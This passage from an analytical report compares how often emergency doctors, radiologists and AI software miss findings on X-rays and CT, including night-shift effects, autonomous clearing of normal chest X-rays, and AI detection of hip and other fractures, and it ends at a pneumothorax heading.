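The reported error rate depends at least as much on how thoroughly the researchers looked for missed fractures. If a radiologist's report is the standard, a fracture that both the doctor and the radiologist miss counts as an agreement. In Nijmegen the radiologist also missed 94 of the 289 fractures that the emergency department had missed. Surgeons caught 59 of these at the morning meeting or in the clinic, but missed the other 35. Twelve of the 35 could not be seen on the first X-ray even in hindsight. The hospital could learn of a fracture that everyone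 had missed only if the patient came back, so its figure of 1.1% is surely too low.

Emergency doctors had already missed all 289 fractures, so these were harder to spot than average, and the radiologists' miss rate of a third doesn't apply to fractures in general. The result does show that two human readers tend to make mistakes on the same films. If the radiologist's mistakes were unrelated to the emergency doctor's, the radiologist would miss these fractures no more often than any others.

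Radiologists also did clearly better than other doctors in a test on chest X-rays. In *Deep learning improves physician accuracy in the comprehensive detection of abnormalities*, Anderson, Tarder-Stoll and colleagues (2024) cite earlier work in which doctors missed findings on about 30% of abnormal examinations. In their own test, 24 doctors read 238 chest X-rays without AI or any information about the patient. Measured against a panel of expert radiologists, the doctors had a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 84%. The area under the curve was 0.865 for the radiologists in the group and 0.773 for all 24 doctors. Anderson's team developed the AI tool that the experiment was designed to test, and withholding the patient's history made the task harder than it is in a hospital.

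### CT is a different task

Error rates for CT should not be applied to X-rays, because a CT scan contains hundreds of images and shows many more organs. They still matter here because CT is the usual backup when an X-ray is unclear. In *Predictors of diagnostic errors in computed tomography interpretation by emergency physicians*, Shibata, Yonemitsu and colleagues (2025) followed 2,037 patients at a Japanese university hospital where emergency doctors acted on their own reading of the scan. Radiologists who reviewed the scans within 12 hours found errors in 7.8% of patients and changed the management of 2.6%.

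Radiology trainees make such errors too. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (Dean, Qadi and colleagues, 2026) examined 993 overnight CT and MRI reports in Nottingham. Consultants disagreed with 14.5% of them, and in 5.6% the disagreement could have altered treatment. For scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis, consultants disagreed with 21.6% of reports. A two-year follow-up found no documented harm to any patient whose report had a discrepancy, which the researchers think may be due to the consultants' review the next morning.

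### Whether night itself makes readers worse

The best evidence that night work makes radiologists less accurate comes from an experiment by Aquino and colleagues. Radiologists read 20 bone X-rays, 15 of them with fractures, at the end of a nine-hour day shift and again at the end of a nine-hour night shift. After the night shift they were less accurate and took 36 seconds per case instead of 25. They also took 15 seconds to first fix their eyes on a fracture, instead of 11. Because the same radiologists read the same X-rays after both shifts, differences between day and night patients cannot explain the result. But the experiment used only 20 X-rays, and the readings did not affect any patient's care.

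In hospital records the effect is smaller and sometimes absent. York and colleagues found 18 major discrepancies between midnight and 8 a.m., when 12 were expected, but the excess narrowly missed statistical significance. Their counts give rates of 4.1% of films after midnight, 2.7% in the daytime and 2.3% in the evening. Huhtanen and colleagues found no significant difference in misses between shifts, although they had expected more in the evening and at night. Their study included only 99 errors, so it could have been too small to detect a moderate difference.

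At the Norwegian hospital, 47% of the errors occurred between 8 p.m. and 2 a.m., although only 20% of the correctly diagnosed patients came during those hours. Between 2 a.m. and 8 a.m., when the interns should have been most tired, they missed nothing. Hallas and Ellingsen conclude that fatigue was probably not the main cause. They suggest that people with minor injuries finish their work and housework before going to hospital, so subtle fractures arrive in the evening, while only people with obvious injuries travel through the Arctic at 4 a.m. This explanation is plausible but untested, and only 3% of patients arrived between 2 a.m. and 8 a.m., so the absence of errors in that period is weak evidence. In Nijmegen, errors peaked earlier, with 49% of missed fractures occurring between 4 p.m. and 9 p.m. The researchers attribute this to crowding in the department.

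Several groups have found that radiologists make no more errors at night, or even make fewer. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* covers 8,338 emergency reports by 14 junior readers, whose seniors corrected 25% of daytime reports and 22% of night-time ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Aquino et al. cite a children's radiology service where colleagues flagged the fewest errors in reports written between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., although the workload per radiologist was highest then. In Nottingham, the discrepancy rate did not vary significantly with the hour of the night.

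Aquino and colleagues also cite a study that pooled radiographs, ultrasound and CT and found major discrepancies in 0.13% of examinations by day and 0.14% overnight. The difference is statistically significant, as even trivial differences can be in very large samples, and amounts to one extra major discrepancy in 10,000 examinations.

Long shifts and heavy workloads may cause more errors than working at night does. *Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy* (Hanna, Lamoureux and colleagues, 2018) analysed 2.9 million examinations read by remote radiologists. Errors occurred on average nine hours into a shift and peaked between the tenth and twelfth hours. The trade publication Radiology Business reports that trainees at another institution had nearly three times the odds of a miss on busy shifts.

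Misreadings may also be more likely to affect patients' management at night. In the Japanese CT study, emergency doctors misread the scans of 7.7% of patients at night and 7.8% by day. But errors that required a change of management affected 3.0% of patients at night and 1.9% by day, and the difference remained after adjustment for other factors. Two or three emergency doctors worked there during the day and one at night. A colleague's opinion may have kept some daytime misreadings from leading to the wrong management, but Shibata and colleagues did not test this.

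Software does not get tired, but these studies indicate that the resulting gain for radiographs would be modest. A tool that helped at night would mostly have to catch what rested emergency doctors also miss.

### What a radiologist does besides finding the abnormality

Radiologists compare a new X-ray with the patient's old ones, because a shadow that was already there three years ago is rarely the cause of a new emergency. Aquino and colleagues cite American guidance that remote radiologists should have the full medical record and all previous images, and that they and the treating doctor should be able to reach each other easily. This guidance is expert advice and does not include an estimate of how many errors the old images prevent.

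The patient's history also helps. Mattijssen-Horstink and colleagues believe that brief request forms explain many of their radiologists' misses, but they did not examine the forms. The emergency doctor has an advantage over any remote reader, human or AI, because she can press on the bone. In 38% of the Dutch misses, treatment did not change in the first week, mostly because the doctor had already started the right treatment based on the examination. For example, every patient with a suspected scaphoid fracture received a cast regardless of what the X-ray showed.

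Someone also has to judge whether the image is adequate for detecting the suspected problem. A chest X-ray taken with the patient lying flat is a poor test for free gas, so a normal reading does little to rule it out. Aydin and colleagues recommend a reading station near the emergency department, partly so that the radiologist can watch images as they are taken, but they give no measurement of the benefit.

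Some fractures do not show on an X-ray, and a radiologist may then advise a different test. Mattijssen-Horstink and colleagues cite estimates that this is true of 2–10% of patients with hip pain after an injury. "No fracture seen" is a correct reading of these patients' X-rays, but it is dangerous to send them home on that basis. The Dutch doctors also missed seven of 38 hip socket fractures, and CT scans revealed most of these seven the next morning. There is no record of how often a radiologist, rather than the treating doctor, advised the scan.

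Finally, the radiologist may telephone, though Aydin and colleagues note that radiologists usually reserve calls for life-threatening findings because calls take time and interrupt other work. According to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Interdepartmental Communication in Emergency Radiology*, a radiologist who reads the film hours later can flag a disagreement only if emergency staff have written down their own opinion of it. The correction also has to reach the patient. In *Patient recalls associated with resident-to-attending radiology report discrepancies*, the researchers lost track of 73 of 759 adults whom a large hospital had recalled after corrected CT and MRI reports.

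Researchers have measured the effect of prompt expert reporting as a whole better than the effect of any of its parts. In *The impact of immediate reporting on interpretive discrepancies and patient referral pathways*, Hardy, Snaith and Scally (2013) randomly assigned 1,502 patients with limb and other skeletal injuries to immediate or delayed reporting. Immediate reports significantly reduced the emergency department's errors, but did not eliminate them, and prevented errors that would have required a recall. They did not change how many patients the department discharged, referred to clinics or admitted. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than any of the retrospective records. However, the trial covered only skeletal injuries, so it does not measure the benefit of a radiologist calling the surgeon when a patient has a perforation.

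### Which human the software has to beat

One side of the dispute judges AI against the care hospitals now provide. On this view, if an emergency doctor would otherwise read the X-ray alone, software that improves on her reading makes patients safer, and requiring it to match a radiologist would deny them that improvement. Anderson and colleagues similarly argue that AI could reduce misdiagnosis where radiologists are unavailable.

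One argument against comparing AI with a lone intern is that a radiologist is seldom truly unavailable. A hospital with a network connection can pay one elsewhere to read the X-ray, look up the old images and telephone the surgeon. Hallas and Ellingsen proposed this for their Arctic hospital in 2006. On this view, working without a radiologist is a staffing decision, so the software should have to match the remote service that the hospital chose not to buy.

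The first argument is right about software that adds a second opinion, but such software shouldn't be judged by whether it beats the doctor. Suppose a doctor and a tool each miss 10% of fractures. If they make their errors independently, only 1% of fractures escape both, but if they always miss the same ones, the tool adds nothing. The Nijmegen radiologists show that the errors of two human readers overlap, and software may well miss the same faint lines. A hospital therefore needs to know how many of its doctors' misses the tool catches and whether the doctors then believe it, which requires experiments on doctors reading with AI.

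Published detection rates for software and clinicians aren't directly comparable. The Leipzig software found 93% of fractures and the Norwegian interns found 97%, but this doesn't show that the interns were better, because the studies checked for missed fractures differently. Radiologists reviewed every Leipzig film, whereas the Norwegian researchers searched old records for diagnoses that had later changed. A fair comparison would test software and clinicians on the same films, against the same reference standard, with enough abnormal cases.

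The second argument is right when the software would replace a human reader or be used to justify not hiring one. A hospital that drops its remote service because it has bought AI has to show that patients will be no worse off, and showing that the AI outperforms an unsupported intern is not enough. Remote radiologists are an imperfect standard, though. Aquino and colleagues cite a comparison of readings of children's injuries in which radiology trainees and remote radiologists without specialist paediatric training had similar discrepancy rates.

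The importance of the comparator depends on the injury. For limb X-rays, the randomised trial suggests that prompt expert reporting prevents errors without changing where most patients go next, so a good tool plus a morning review might recover much of the benefit. For the man with a rigid abdomen, matching either comparator would not be enough, because even a perfect reading of his X-ray cannot rule out a perforation. The emergency doctor can order the scan without waiting for that reading.

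## AI that clears normal chest X-rays without a human reader

Clearing tools, whose result stands as the report without a human reader, are most developed for chest X-rays. They are attractive where radiologists are scarce. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 330,000 X-rays in the UK have waited more than 30 days for a report. Many of those must be normal, and if software could reliably pick them out, radiologists could get to the others sooner.

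### How the sorting works

The software scores the image for each abnormality it can detect, and must then combine the scores into one. In *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) calculated a normality score by subtracting the highest of ten abnormality scores from 100. If an image scores 12 for fluid around the lung and less for the other nine abnormalities, its normality score is 88. One suspicious area is therefore enough to lower the score, even if the rest of the chest looks healthy, but an abnormality outside the ten may not lower it.

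If the normality score is above a strict threshold, the software reports the chest X-ray as normal, and no human has to read it. Every other image goes to a radiologist, whether it scored high for a tumour or fell just short of the threshold.

If the software wrongly clears an abnormal X-ray, nobody may notice until the patient comes back, whereas a normal X-ray sent to a radiologist takes a minute to read. Developers therefore set the threshold to avoid wrong clearances, even though the software then sends radiologists many normal X-rays.

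### The Danish test of ChestLink

Oxipit sells ChestLink, which is certified in Europe to report normal chest X-rays on its own. Plesner, Müller and colleagues tested it in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), using X-rays from four hospitals in and around Copenhagen taken in January 2020. The 1,529 adults included emergency patients, inpatients and outpatients. Two chest radiologists labelled each image without seeing the AI result, and a third settled disagreements.

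| | Abnormal | Normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChestLink passes to a radiologist | 1,090 | 309 | 1,399 |
| ChestLink clears | 10 | 120 | 130 |
| Total | 1,100 | 429 | 1,529 |

ChestLink caught 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal images, a sensitivity of 99.1%. It caught all but one of the 617 that the radiologists had classed as critical. It cleared 120 of the 429 normal images, a specificity of 28%. This would have saved radiologists from reporting 7.8% of all the images.

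Nine of the ten misses were findings of little consequence, such as an extra rib in the neck or slight wear in the spine. The critical one was a faint pneumonia in a 44-year-old man with chest pain and breathlessness, which a CT scan revealed five hours later. The radiologist who wrote the original report had missed it too, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-rays* (2023). One critical miss among 130 cleared images is compatible with a true critical-miss rate of up to about 4%.

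On the same X-rays, the hospitals' original reports identified only 72.3% of the abnormal images and 93.5% of the critical ones, partly because these hospitals do not routinely report unremarkable findings. Such findings made up 190 of the 299 abnormalities missing from the reports, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*.

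ChestLink also reached its sensitivity by passing more than nine in ten images on to a radiologist. A radiologist who called every image abnormal would have 100% sensitivity. The radiologists in the comparison correctly called 91.8% of the normal images normal, while ChestLink did so for 28%. Plesner and colleagues consider the comparison meaningless, because the software only has to avoid missing abnormalities, while a radiologist must also avoid false alarms.

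The same group made a fairer comparison a year later in 1,961 patients, using a commercial tool with an adjustable threshold. RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) reports that they set the software to miss exactly as many abnormal images as the radiologists' reports had, 158 of 1,231. A chest radiologist then graded the misses without knowing whether they came from the software or the reports. The software's misses were more serious on average, and AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* adds that the reports contained fewer critical misses. Plesner suggests that radiologists, unlike the software, read an image with the patient's symptoms in mind. He concludes that software issuing automatic normal reports must be more sensitive than a radiologist just to maintain the current standard of care.

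### Eleven studies and their average

Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) pooled 11 studies of this kind of sorting in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*. Sensitivity was 97.8% (95% confidence interval 94.8% to 99.1%). Specificity was 94.8%, but its interval ran from 53.0% to 99.7%, too wide to be useful to a hospital. The researchers concluded that the software is ready for clinical practice, but they rated the certainty of the evidence as low and judged five of the 11 studies to be at high risk of bias.

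Their table lists 28% as the share of images that ChestLink cleared in Denmark, but that is the specificity, the share of normal images cleared. ChestLink cleared 8.5% of all images, or 7.8% without the ten misses. The table has the same error for the Dutch study by Schalekamp and colleagues, listing 53% when the share of all images was 18.8%. The average share cleared, 42.3%, is supposed to be weighted by study size, but it equals the unweighted mean of the table's 12 rows (one study supplied two datasets). Correcting the Danish and Dutch rows lowers it to about 38%. The mean for the eight hospital datasets alone is about 23%.

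The review relies most on a Moscow study that several of the review's authors also wrote. In that study, software sorted 575,549 chest X-rays from preventive check-ups as they arrived and cleared 54.8% of them. It missed 290 abnormal images. Costs fell by 43.7% over five months. No other study in the review tested sorting on this scale in routine service.

However, the review lists no false alarms in Moscow, which is hard to believe of software meant to be cautious. Its counts also imply that 45% of people at a preventive check-up had an abnormal X-ray, although the review gives 1% to 20% as the usual range. Every image that the software passed on was probably counted as abnormal. If only 10% of the images were abnormal, the software missed 0.5% of those instead of 0.1%, and its specificity was about 61% instead of 100%. That would still be a good result, and much closer to those of other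 studies.

At the other extreme, the review reports that Indian software caught only 66.7% of abnormal images, but this figure is probably wrong too. Subramanian and Jaikumar (2025), in *Autonomous AI for Multi-Pathology Detection in Chest X-Rays*, claim a sensitivity of over 95%. The developer 5C Network's own summary, published under the same title (2025), gives 99.6% for separating normal from abnormal.

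Vasilev and colleagues calculated the 66.7% sensitivity from other published measures. Their counts include only 3,033 abnormal images in just over a million, which is implausibly few for software running in hospitals and diagnostic centres. The 1,011 misses are almost exactly 0.1% of the cleared images, so the calculation may have started from a negative predictive value rounded to 99.9%. With so few abnormal images, any sensitivity from 57% to 80% would fit that rounded value. The developer's figures could still be wrong, and an independent team should test them.

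The review's prospective study, from a Singapore general hospital, is more relevant to emergency care. The software caught 97.6% of abnormal images. It cleared 5,989 of the 20,944 images (28.6%), but 299 of those, or one in 20, were abnormal. The AI result was available on average 819 minutes (nearly 14 hours) before the radiologist approved a report, although the treating doctor would normally have looked at the X-ray long before the report arrived.

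Vasilev and colleagues propose having two independent AI products read every image, with any doubt resolved in the patient's favour. They expect this to eliminate the remaining clinically significant errors, but it can only do so if the two products never miss the same abnormality. RSNA's *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-Ray* shows an X-ray of a 31-year-old woman with a month-long cough and a faint opacity beside her heart. All four commercial tools in a Danish test missed the opacity, but the radiologist reported it.

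### What counts as normal

Radiologists have no agreed definition of a normal chest X-ray. A healthy 20-year-old's may show nothing unusual, but most 70-year-olds have an old scar, a hardened artery or some wear in the spine. The Danish team's 2023 definition of normal excluded any chronic change or anatomical variant, such as an extra rib. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* (Kumar, Patel and colleagues, 2024) defined a normal X-ray as one that required no further imaging or follow-up.

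In the Dutch study, the software's error rate depends heavily on which missed findings count as errors. Three chest radiologists sorted 1,670 X-rays into five grades: normal, clinically irrelevant findings, clinically relevant findings, urgent and critical. With a strict threshold, the software cleared 314 images. Of those clearances, 60 (19%) were wrong if any finding counts as an error, 15 (5%) if only clinically relevant or worse findings count, and four (1.3%) if only urgent and critical findings count.

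One of the four urgent misses was a mass at the root of the left lung, which CT confirmed. Schalekamp and colleagues suspect that the software missed it because it was outside the area the product checks for widening of the central chest. Another was a nodule that earlier scans had already shown to be a harmless lymph node. The other two were a small patch of possible infection and suspected scarring from old tuberculosis.

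The software can clear more X-rays under a looser definition of normal. In their 2024 study, the Danish researchers counted images with only minor findings as unremarkable, so 730 of the 1,961 images qualified. When the threshold was set to miss 0.1% of the remarkable images, the software cleared 24.5% of the unremarkable ones. At 1% it cleared 47.1%, and at 2% it cleared 52.7%, which is about a fifth of all the X-rays. At these settings it had fewer critical misses than the radiologists' reports. Nash and colleagues want the profession or regulators to agree on a definition before any hospital uses such software. They also want manufacturers to publish the definitions they use.

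The reference standard can also make the software look more accurate than it is. The Danish researchers used a panel of chest radiologists. If they had relied on the hospitals' original reports, the missed pneumonia would have counted as a correct clearance, because the report also called that X-ray normal. *Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings* (2022), a study from primary care in Oulu, Finland, had this weakness. According to Schalekamp and colleagues, its standard came from an automated reading of the original reports, and experts reviewed only the images where the report and the AI disagreed. Its sensitivity of 99.8% for significant abnormalities therefore excludes any that both the report and the AI missed.

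### Why screening results look better than hospital results

The largest study in the review comes from the United Arab Emirates, where visa applicants must have a chest X-ray. *Post-deployment performance of a deep learning algorithm* (AlJasmi, Ghonim and colleagues, 2024) compared Qure.ai's software with radiologists' readings of 1,309,443 images. The median age was 35, and the radiologists called 1.5% of the images abnormal. The software cleared 71.5% of all images, with a negative predictive value of 99.92%.

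The researchers, several of whom work for Qure.ai, point out that calling every image normal would have achieved 98.5%. The reference standard was a single radiologist's reading, which may not have been independent of the software because the centres were already using it.

The table below compares this study with five others, ordered by how many images were abnormal. It leaves out Moscow and India because their counts are doubtful. The Korean and Singaporean figures come from the review by Vasilev and colleagues, and the Dutch figures are for the strict threshold.

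| Setting | Images that were abnormal | Abnormal images caught | Normal images cleared | Share of all images cleared | Cleared images that were abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emirates, visa screening | 1.5% | 96% | 73% | 71.5% | 0.08% |
| Korea, health screening | 11% | 97% | 48% | 42.9% | 0.7% |
| Frimley, England, GP and outpatient referrals | 12% | 97% | 76% | 66.7% | 0.6% |
| Singapore, general hospital | 61% | 98% | 69% | 28.6% | 5% |
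| Netherlands, two hospitals | 71% | 95% | 53% | 18.8% | 19% |
| Denmark, four hospitals | 72% | 99% | 28% | 8.5% | 8% |

ChestLink caught a larger share of abnormal images in Denmark than Qure.ai's software did in the Emirates, but the images it cleared were about 100 times as likely to be abnormal. Most of that difference arose because abnormal images were much more common in Denmark. If ChestLink had the same sensitivity and specificity among the visa applicants in the Emirates as it did in Denmark, it would clear about 28% of all images instead of 8.5%, and about one in 2,000 cleared images would be abnormal instead of one in 13.

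Kumar and colleagues made a similar calculation for another version of the Qure.ai product, which they tested on 522 X-rays from Frimley. The negative predictive value was 99.4% when 88% of the images were normal, and would have been 89% if only a quarter had been normal, as in the Danish and Dutch hospitals. Only 64 of the images were abnormal. The software missed two of them, including one that showed a lung cancer.

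Software clears a smaller share of normal images in some places partly because the patients are older, not because of prevalence. In the Emirates, the software cleared 78% of normal images from people aged 18 to 35, 67% from those aged 36 to 65, and only 37% from those over 65. AlJasmi and colleagues think it may have been flagging harmless findings such as old rib fractures and long-standing nodules. The median patient in the Danish study was 69. Hospitals therefore have fewer normal X-rays to clear, and those are harder to recognise as normal.

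The results also depend on the threshold for calling an image abnormal. After the visa centres adjusted theirs in August 2021, the share of abnormal images caught rose from about 94% to 98%, and the share of normal images cleared fell from about 76% to 70%. In Frimley, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.15 would have caught every abnormality, including the cancer, but cleared only 52% of normal images instead of 76%.

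Vasilev and colleagues also found that AI performed worse in hospitals, with a sensitivity of 96.2% and a specificity of 70%, compared with 99.9% and 100% in the general population. AI surely does perform worse in hospitals, but the size of the gap is doubtful, because the 100% specificity depends on the counts from Moscow and India, and in the Korean screening study the software cleared fewer than half of the normal images.

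### Acutely ill patients at night

An emergency department at night is one of the least useful places for a clearing tool. In the Danish study, ChestLink correctly cleared 11.6% of outpatients' X-rays but only 6.2% of emergency patients'. At that rate, about 940 of every 1,000 chest X-rays in an emergency department would still need a human reader, including those of nearly all the seriously ill patients. With no radiologist in the building, that reader would be the emergency doctor, who would have looked at the X-rays anyway.

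A doctor deciding whether to call a surgeon would learn very little if ChestLink did not clear an X-ray. Of all the Danish X-rays, 72% were abnormal, compared with 78% of those ChestLink did not clear. A radiologist can work with that, because they read the whole image anyway, but the doctor needs to know what the abnormality is.

The experts in these studies judged only the X-ray, so an AI that cleared a man with a perforation but no visible gas on his X-ray would be counted as correct. Nash and colleagues give the less urgent example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if his chest X-ray is normal.

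The high figures for critical findings are also weak evidence about surgical emergencies. The 617 critical images in Denmark included pneumonia, which is far more common than free gas, so the 99.8% figure may not apply to perforations. The Dutch study used a narrower critical category that included pneumothorax and free gas in the abdomen. The software cleared none of these images, but there were only 19, so the result is compatible with a miss rate of up to 15%.

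These studies left out many of the sickest patients. Plesner and colleagues used only posteroanterior films, for which the patient usually stands facing the detector. Patients too ill to stand are X-rayed in bed, from the front. The Dutch researchers excluded 297 bedside films, arguing that few such films are normal and that doctors use them to monitor patients rather than to exclude disease. That is reasonable for a ward, but less so for a resuscitation room, where a bedside film may be the patient's first image.

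A hospital could make the software clear more images by loosening the threshold. At the manufacturer's default setting, the Dutch software cleared 753 images, which was 45% of the total instead of 19%. But 28 of the cleared images, about one in 27, had urgent findings. If nobody reads the cleared images, the hospital also loses its usual way of discovering such misses.

The strict setting is more defensible for the morning backlog. If 50 chest X-rays from the emergency department are waiting when the radiologist arrives at 8 a.m., ChestLink might remove three of them. That would save less than 6% of the reading time, because normal X-rays are the quickest to read, as Schalekamp and colleagues note.

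## Accuracy on findings that can lead to surgery

Detection tools, unlike clearing tools, mark specific findings, such as a broken hip or free gas in the abdomen. Their accuracy when used alone varies widely by finding. Some now equal or beat radiologists at spotting a broken hip, but a product that did well on fractures in a Madrid emergency department missed most of the dislocations.

### Hip fractures

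The femoral neck is the short section of bone connecting the ball of the hip joint to the shaft of the thigh bone. When it breaks, the choice of operation depends largely on whether the pieces have shifted. Surgeons grade this on the Garden scale, where grades I and II mean the pieces are still in place and grades III and IV mean they have shifted. Surgeons usually use screws to fix a fracture that is still in place, and often replace the joint if an older patient's fracture has shifted.

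A displaced fracture is usually obvious on the X-ray, but an undisplaced one may show only as a faint line. If a doctor misses it and the patient keeps walking, the pieces can shift. *Development and validation of a deep-learning model* lists this among the harms of late diagnosis and cites misdiagnosis rates of 7–14% for hip fractures.

The strongest recent result comes from OccuNet, a model that Nai-Feng Tian and colleagues in Wenzhou, China, built to detect femoral-neck fractures. AuntMinnie's *AI model on par with experts in finding femoral-neck fractures* describes their study, published in *Radiology* in September 2026. The study covered 2,576 patients with suspected hip injuries at four hospitals between 2009 and 2025. All had CT or MRI as well as an X-ray, and the team used the CT or MRI to determine whether the hip was broken. They trained the model on 810 patients and tested it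 on the other 1,766, including 1,006 in three external test sets. OccuNet found 97.5% of the fractures and correctly cleared 98.8% of the patients without one.

In 189 patients, the first X-ray showed no definite fracture but a scan revealed a Garden I or II fracture. OccuNet flagged 94.7% of these fractures, while radiologists found 86.2% and emergency doctors 68.8%. When the doctors could see OccuNet's result, radiologists' sensitivity for all femoral neck fractures rose from 93.7% to 97.2%, and emergency doctors' rose from 84.3% to 95.6%. Radiologists also read 15% faster, and emergency doctors 19% faster.

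Radiologists found 86% of the fractures on X-rays that had supposedly shown no definite fracture, which is odd. Presumably many were visible to someone looking hard for them, in a test where broken hips were common. A busy emergency doctor might look less hard than the doctors in the test, but she can also check the patient for signs of a fracture, such as being unable to stand.

The selection of patients is a bigger problem. A CT or MRI scan is a much better reference standard than a radiologist's opinion of the same X-ray. (Scans can still miss fractures. *Delayed Diagnosis of an Occult Femoral Neck Fracture* describes one that neither MRI nor an advanced form of CT revealed.) But requiring a scan excludes patients whom doctors treated or sent home based on the X-ray alone. Some of those patients had obvious fractures and others had only bruises, so OccuNet's accuracy among all patients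 with a painful hip could be higher or lower than in the study.

OccuNet has also been tested only on stored images, and no doctor has treated a patient on the basis of its results. The researchers call for prospective studies, as do Dyan Flores and Tatiane Cantarelli of the University of Ottawa in an accompanying editorial. Flores and Cantarelli want trials to compare ways of diagnosing patients with AI, CT and MRI, and to measure patient outcomes, crowding and cost as well as accuracy.

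Hospitals will be tempted to use a tool like OccuNet to avoid scans. According to AuntMinnie, earlier reports suggest that about 40% of patients with negative or unclear X-rays turn out to have a fracture on CT or MRI. Of 1,000 such patients, OccuNet would flag about 379 of the 400 with fractures. If its overall specificity holds for unclear X-rays, it would clear 614 patients, 21 of whom would have a broken hip. That 3.4% risk is too high to send them home without a scan. If only 5% of the patients had a fracture, the risk among those cleared would be about 0.3%. OccuNet might therefore justify skipping the scan for someone who walked in with a sore hip, but not for someone who cannot put weight on the leg. A flag is useful in both groups, since about four in five flags would be right even if only 5% of patients had a fracture.

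BoneView, a product already on sale, did similarly well in a test in Brandenburg, Germany. Salzmann, Diallo and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence‐based diagnosis of non‐displaced femoral neck fractures shows excellent sensitivity*, ran it on X-rays from 197 patients with undisplaced fractures and on 197 X-rays of bruised but unbroken hips. BoneView missed two fractures and raised one false alarm. The hospital's routine radiology reports had missed 15 fractures.

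Salzmann and colleagues argue that the software could spare patients confirmatory scans. Of the 116 patients with fractures who had CT, BoneView gave a definite flag for 30 whose radiologist's report was doubtful or negative. But skipping the scan in such a case means operating on the basis of a flag that the radiologist could not confirm, and because the test included only 197 unbroken hips, the true false-alarm rate could be nearly 3%. The reference standard, the diagnosis at discharge, was also weaker than OccuNet's. Only 62 of the 197 comparison films were accompanied by a CT scan, so some of the others may have been of hips with a fracture that everyone missed.

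Other tools raise far more false alarms. Bonde, Kjærgaard and colleagues (2026), in *Hip fracture detection on radiographs using an artificial intelligence-based support tool*, tested a commercial product on 246 hip examinations in Denmark. On its own, it had a sensitivity of 99% but a specificity of only 73%, while junior doctors reading without it had a specificity of 90%. If 5% of patients had a fracture, only about one in six of those the tool flagged would have one, and surgeons would soon stop responding to its flags at night.

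OccuNet's figures are also well above the average for earlier models. *Artificial intelligence for hip fracture detection and outcome prediction* (Lex, Di Michele and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 18 studies of models that detect hip fractures on X-rays and found a mean sensitivity of 89.3% and specificity of 87.5%. The models made slightly fewer errors than expert clinicians, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The technology has probably improved since then, but a hospital should still ask for results on the exact product it plans to buy.

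### Other fractures and dislocations

Software for the rest of the skeleton has to cover dozens of bones, and good average accuracy can hide serious weaknesses on some of them. In *Diagnostic Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Software*, Díaz Moreno, Cano Alonso and colleagues (2025) tested a Milvue product on 792 limb and pelvis X-rays from the Madrid emergency department, using a senior radiologist's reading as the reference standard. The software had a sensitivity of 95.8% for fractures, compared with 90.6% for a first-year radiology trainee, and both had a specificity of about 98%.

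These percentages and BoneView's published sensitivity of 99.0% for undisplaced hip fractures exclude every film that the reader marked as "doubtful". The table includes those films. The Madrid counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Study | Reader | Definitely identified | Marked doubtful | Missed | All fractures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salzmann and colleagues | BoneView | 189 | 6 | 2 | 197 |
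| Salzmann and colleagues | Radiologists | 160 | 22 | 15 | 197 |
| Díaz Moreno and colleagues | Milvue | 114 | 15 | 5 | 134 |
| Díaz Moreno and colleagues | First-year trainee | 116 | 6 | 12 | 134 |

In Madrid the software found 85% of the fractures and the trainee 87% when only definite marks are counted. When doubtful marks are also counted, the software found 96% and the trainee 91%. The software's lead therefore depends on the treating doctor taking its doubtful marks seriously, although 43 of those 58 marks were false. In Brandenburg the software was ahead on both counts. Both products mark doubtful findings with a dashed box, and a hospital has to decide before the night shift what its doctors should do when they see one. Repeating the examination takes little effort, but a CT scan for every dashed box would be hard to justify.

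The software failed most clearly on dislocations, flagging only seven of about 20. The trainee correctly identified 14 of the 18 on which they gave a definite answer. The software did not flag any dislocations of the acromioclavicular joint, where the collarbone meets the shoulder blade, even as doubtful. With so few cases, the software's true sensitivity for dislocations could be anywhere from 15% to 59%, which is poor even at the top of the range.

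Doctors rarely overlook larger dislocations, because the joint looks and feels wrong. The Glasgow emergency doctors in York and colleagues' study missed only one of 104 ankle dislocations. The greater risk is that a doctor who has come to rely on the software for fractures will also rule out a subtle dislocation because the software didn't flag it.

Fractures of the scaphoid, a small bone at the base of the thumb, are also known to be easy to miss. AuntMinnieEurope's *Dutch show how AI can lend a hand with wrist fractures* describes an earlier algorithm that found 78% of scaphoid fractures on a set of 190 X-rays, with a specificity of 84%. Because it missed 22% of the fractures, a negative result could not replace the usual precaution of a cast and a follow-up check.

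*SimonMed leads largest global study of AI in X-ray* (Business News This Week, 2026) reports the largest test of fracture software, in which the company AZmed's product had a sensitivity of 97.4% and a specificity of 96.4% on 195,706 bone and joint examinations. The article is a press release from SimonMed, an American chain of imaging centres that uses the product and supplied data for its regulatory clearance. The sample is large enough that chance error isn't a concern. But common, easy fractures dominate any such collection, so a product could miss most scaphoid fractures or dislocations without lowering its overall sensitivity much.

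*Künstliche Intelligenz in der Frakturerkennung* (2026), a German-language article on fracture software, argues for using these tools to rule out fractures, because doing so reliably could save patients unnecessary scans and radiation. It also acknowledges that most of the evidence is retrospective and that accuracy alone does not show that patients receive better care. The case for ruling out fractures with software is strongest where a mistake is easy to correct, as with a sprained ankle whose X-ray a radiologist will check in the morning.

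### Pneumothorax

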